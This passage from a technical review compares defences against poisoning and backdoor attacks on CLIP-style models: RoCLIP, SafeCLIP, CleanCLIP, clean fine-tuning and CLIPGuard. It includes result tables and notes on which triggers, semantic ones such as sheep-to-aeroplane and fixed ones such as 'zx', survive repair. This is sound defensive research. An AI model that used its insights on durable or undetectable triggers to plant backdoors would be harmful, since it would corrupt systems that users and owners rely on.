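Yao and colleagues tested the defences RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP aims to repair a model that has already learned the attack by fine-tuning it on clean data, with a separate objective for each encoder. The image encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image, and the text encoder learns to do the same for captions. This should move the embedding of an image with an artificial patch back towards those of images with similar content.

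The team trained models with RoCLIP or SafeCLIP for 10 epochs. For CleanCLIP, they fine-tuned the poisoned models for 10 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from the pretraining data. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for the comparison captions first, then the percentage for ToxicTextCLIP's captions. The comparison captions came from the older method in the single-image attack and were randomly selected in the backdoor attacks.

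| Attack and measure | Training data | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, ASR | Conceptual Captions | 62.50 / 95.83 | 33.33 / 70.83 | 25.00 / 64.17 | 45.83 / 75.00 |
| | YFCC | 66.67 / 91.67 | 50.00 / 75.00 | 16.67 / 54.17 | 58.33 / 83.33 |
| "zx", Hit@1 | Conceptual Captions | 72.13 / 92.66 | 37.85 / 48.21 | 13.63 / 29.72 | 66.65 / 90.66 |
| | YFCC | 50.47 / 70.62 | 20.90 / 25.87 | 12.78 / 23.51 | 29.00 / 58.19 |
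| Sentence, Hit@1 | Conceptual Captions | 64.41 / 98.68 | 57.82 / 91.15 | 20.17 / 60.96 | 56.29 / 86.63 |
| | YFCC | 67.04 / 79.10 | 55.56 / 72.69 | 17.33 / 41.51 | 40.87 / 56.48 |

All three defences lowered every score, although Yao and colleagues say that their attacks bypass them. "Bypass" is fair for some results, such as those on Conceptual Captions, where CleanCLIP lowered the "zx" backdoor's score by only two percentage points. It describes SafeCLIP's results poorly, because SafeCLIP cut the same backdoor's Hit@1 from 92.66% to 29.72%. But SafeCLIP did not remove the backdoor, since a boat still appeared in the first ten results for 67.73% of queries, compared with 5.84% for a clean model.

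On Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP reduced the number of successful single-image attacks from 23 to 17 and CleanCLIP to 18, so the two defences do not really differ. SafeCLIP's 64.17% is the impossible figure noted earlier and probably means about 15 successes.

The defences did worse in these tests than in their designers' own, even against ordinary captions. The older method succeeded on 8 of 24 photographs with RoCLIP and 6 of 24 with SafeCLIP, whereas the designers had reported at most 2 of 16 with RoCLIP and none with SafeCLIP on similar data. Better captions can't explain that gap, but training length might, because the designers trained for 24 epochs with RoCLIP and 48 with SafeCLIP. Yao and colleagues don't give their other settings for the two defences, and SafeCLIP's sorting is sensitive to such choices. They also don't report the defended models' accuracy on ordinary images, so any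 loss of accuracy from the defences is unknown.

ToxicTextCLIP's selector and generator seem to matter more when the model has a defence. After CleanCLIP, the attack on Conceptual Captions succeeded on 13 photographs without the selector, 14 without the generator and 18 with both. On YFCC the counts were 12, 13 and 20. Without a defence, removing either component reduced the count by only two or three. Captions that agree closely on one class may therefore produce an association that is harder to remove, although each count comes from a single small test.

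Yao and colleagues again used class names to score the single-image attack, so these results don't show whether a defence also works for descriptions that avoid the class name.

### Clean fine-tuning of the sheep model

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler repair on the model that returned aeroplanes for sheep. They fine-tuned it on Visual Genome, this time without poisoned pairs, using the ordinary contrastive loss. After 50 steps, Hit@10 for sheep queries had fallen from 0.936 to 0.032, the same as for the pretrained model.

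The paper gives a batch size of 128, which would make 6,400 pairs in 50 steps. But it also reports 2,110 steps per epoch, which for a dataset of 540,378 pairs implies a batch size of 256, or 12,800 pairs in 50 steps. Either way, the repair needed less than 3% of the dataset.

The repair did little harm to the model's utility. On Flickr-PASCAL, the repaired model ranked the right image in its top ten for 95.4% of captions, compared with 97.1% for the clean model. On COCO, the figure was 94.5%, up from 83.6%. But Visual Genome takes its photographs from COCO, so the repair data probably included some of the test images. The rise is therefore weak evidence that clean fine-tuning improves a model.

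The team also compared three learning rates, each for five epochs. The table adds the poisoned and pretrained models for comparison.

| Model | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Repaired, learning rate 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.384 | 0.472 | 89.2 |
| Repaired, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 76.6 |
| Repaired, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 41.7 |
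| Pretrained | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 47.9 |

Yang and colleagues prefer the middle rate because it leaves the fewest aeroplanes in the results. But the lowest rate brought the model slightly closer to normal on MinRank and about as close on Hit@10.

The paper counts even the highest rate as effective, since its Hit@5 is 0.480 below the poisoned model's. But its Hit@10 of 0.472 is close to the 0.40 that a random ranking would produce, which suggests that the training damaged the model. A damaged model can also stop returning aeroplanes, so anyone who repeats the experiment should measure utility at this rate, which the paper does not report.

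### Why this repair worked better than CleanCLIP

Clean fine-tuning removed the attack from the sheep model within 50 steps, while 10 epochs of CleanCLIP left most of another attack in place. The amount of clean data doesn't explain the difference, because the CleanCLIP models processed a million pairs (100,000 pairs ten times), at least 78 times as many as the sheep model had by step 50.

The training objective might explain it, but accounts of CleanCLIP differ. Yao and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning the two encoders separately. If their version compared only images with images and captions with captions, it didn't directly push mismatched images and captions apart. But Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, in both of their papers, describe CleanCLIP as using the ordinary paired loss as well as the two separate objectives. If so, CleanCLIP includes everything that repaired the sheep model,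 and a missing paired loss can't be the reason.

Three other explanations are plausible, but they are conjecture, because no experiment here isolates any of them.

The two studies poisoned their models at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues poisoned a model that had already learned about sheep and aeroplanes from 400 million pairs. Ten epochs of fine-tuning may have only weakly overridden that knowledge, in which case clean pairs could quickly restore it. Yao and colleagues' models learned the false association while they were learning everything else, so they had no earlier clean state to return to.

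The repair data also differed. The sheep model trained on a new dataset, whereas the CleanCLIP models trained on pairs they had already seen in pretraining. Training a model on data it already fits changes it only slightly.

The type of attack may matter most for semantic triggers. Clean data contains truthful pairs about sheep and aeroplanes, which contradict the false association between them. It is unlikely to contain "zx" or another copy of one chosen photograph, so it does little to correct those associations directly. This would explain why the "zx" backdoor on Conceptual Captions survived CleanCLIP almost intact. It would also make a semantic trigger easier to remove than a fixed one, if the repair data covers the source concept. A rare concept could be missing from that data and keep its false association.

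One experiment could separate most of these explanations. A tester would poison one model in pretraining and another in fine-tuning, giving each a semantic trigger and a fixed one. The tester would then repair copies of each model with the same clean pairs under both objectives. The test queries should include paraphrases that use words absent from the repair data, because repairing with only captions that contain "sheep" might fix that word and leave "lamb" or "ewe" poisoned.

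### Why trigger reconstruction has little to find

Some defences, such as InverTune, try to reconstruct the trigger pattern from the model, as in the birthday-cake test on Conceptual Captions. The defender can then fine-tune the model to ignore that pattern.

Suppose a semantic trigger makes queries about sheep retrieve photographs of aeroplanes. The photographs are unaltered and the trigger is in the query, which can be worded in many ways, so a defender has no single pattern to find. If the defender searches for text that retrieves aeroplanes, the strongest results would be truthful descriptions of aeroplanes. A strong response to the word "sheep" isn't evidence of poisoning either, because a clean model also responds strongly to it. To detect the attack, the defender has to look at the retrieved pictures and check whether they show the subject of the query.

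A more promising approach is to run a long list of ordinary concepts through the suspect model and a second model, and inspect the concepts whose results differ most. The papers discussed here don't test this. It would take much less work than inspecting the training data, since each model embeds the gallery only once and each query is a few words long. Differences in the two models' training would cause many false alarms, particularly for ambiguous words.

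Recent work on models whose weights are unavailable also focuses on images. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which needs only the model's outputs. It covers one part of an image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Where the embedding moves a lot, CLIPGuard outlines the region, tests whether removing it changes the image's match with the predicted captions, and paints over it if the combined change is large enough.

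The CLIPGuard paper reports attack success rates as low as 1.05%. The triggers include patches, blended patterns and words printed inside pictures, but CLIPGuard relies on the trigger being somewhere in the image. In an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, the region that affects the embedding most is probably the aeroplane. CLIPGuard might therefore leave the picture alone or paint over the aeroplane, and neither would repair the model's response to sheep queries.

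### What a model's owner can do

An owner who has the training data and can afford to retrain has the most options. They can remove suspicious pairs and then train with a defence that limits the damage from any poisoned pairs that remain. Retraining is the main expense. SafeCLIP, one such defence, adds about 30% to the training time with five warm-up epochs, or 17% with one. In the SafeCLIP paper's tests on Conceptual Captions, average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

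RoCLIP adds only about 6% to the time per epoch, but it lowered the same average by 9.7 points. That comparison puts RoCLIP at a disadvantage because its model trained for 24 epochs and the other two for 48. RoCLIP's designers stopped training early because longer training made the attacks more successful.

An owner who has the weights but not the training data can fine-tune on other image-caption pairs. This repair takes the fewest resources and has the best evidence of working against the sheep trigger. The new pairs must be clean, however, and a fresh sample from the same web pages could contain the same poison. When Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman applied CleanCLIP's loss to poisoned data during pretraining, a patch backdoor succeeded 49% of the time, the same rate as with ordinary training. An owner who suspects a particular concept should include many accurate pairs about it, with varied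 wording, and afterwards test that concept separately as well as checking ordinary accuracy.

A company that uses someone else's model through an online service may have neither the training data nor the weights. It can check each result with an independently trained CLIP-style model and hide pictures that the second model scores as a poor match. This would catch an aeroplane in a search for lambs even if nobody knew the trigger. The company would have to embed its whole gallery a second time and run both models on every query. It would also lose correct results that the second model wrongly scored low, and both models could make the same mistake if they were trained on the same poisoned web pages.
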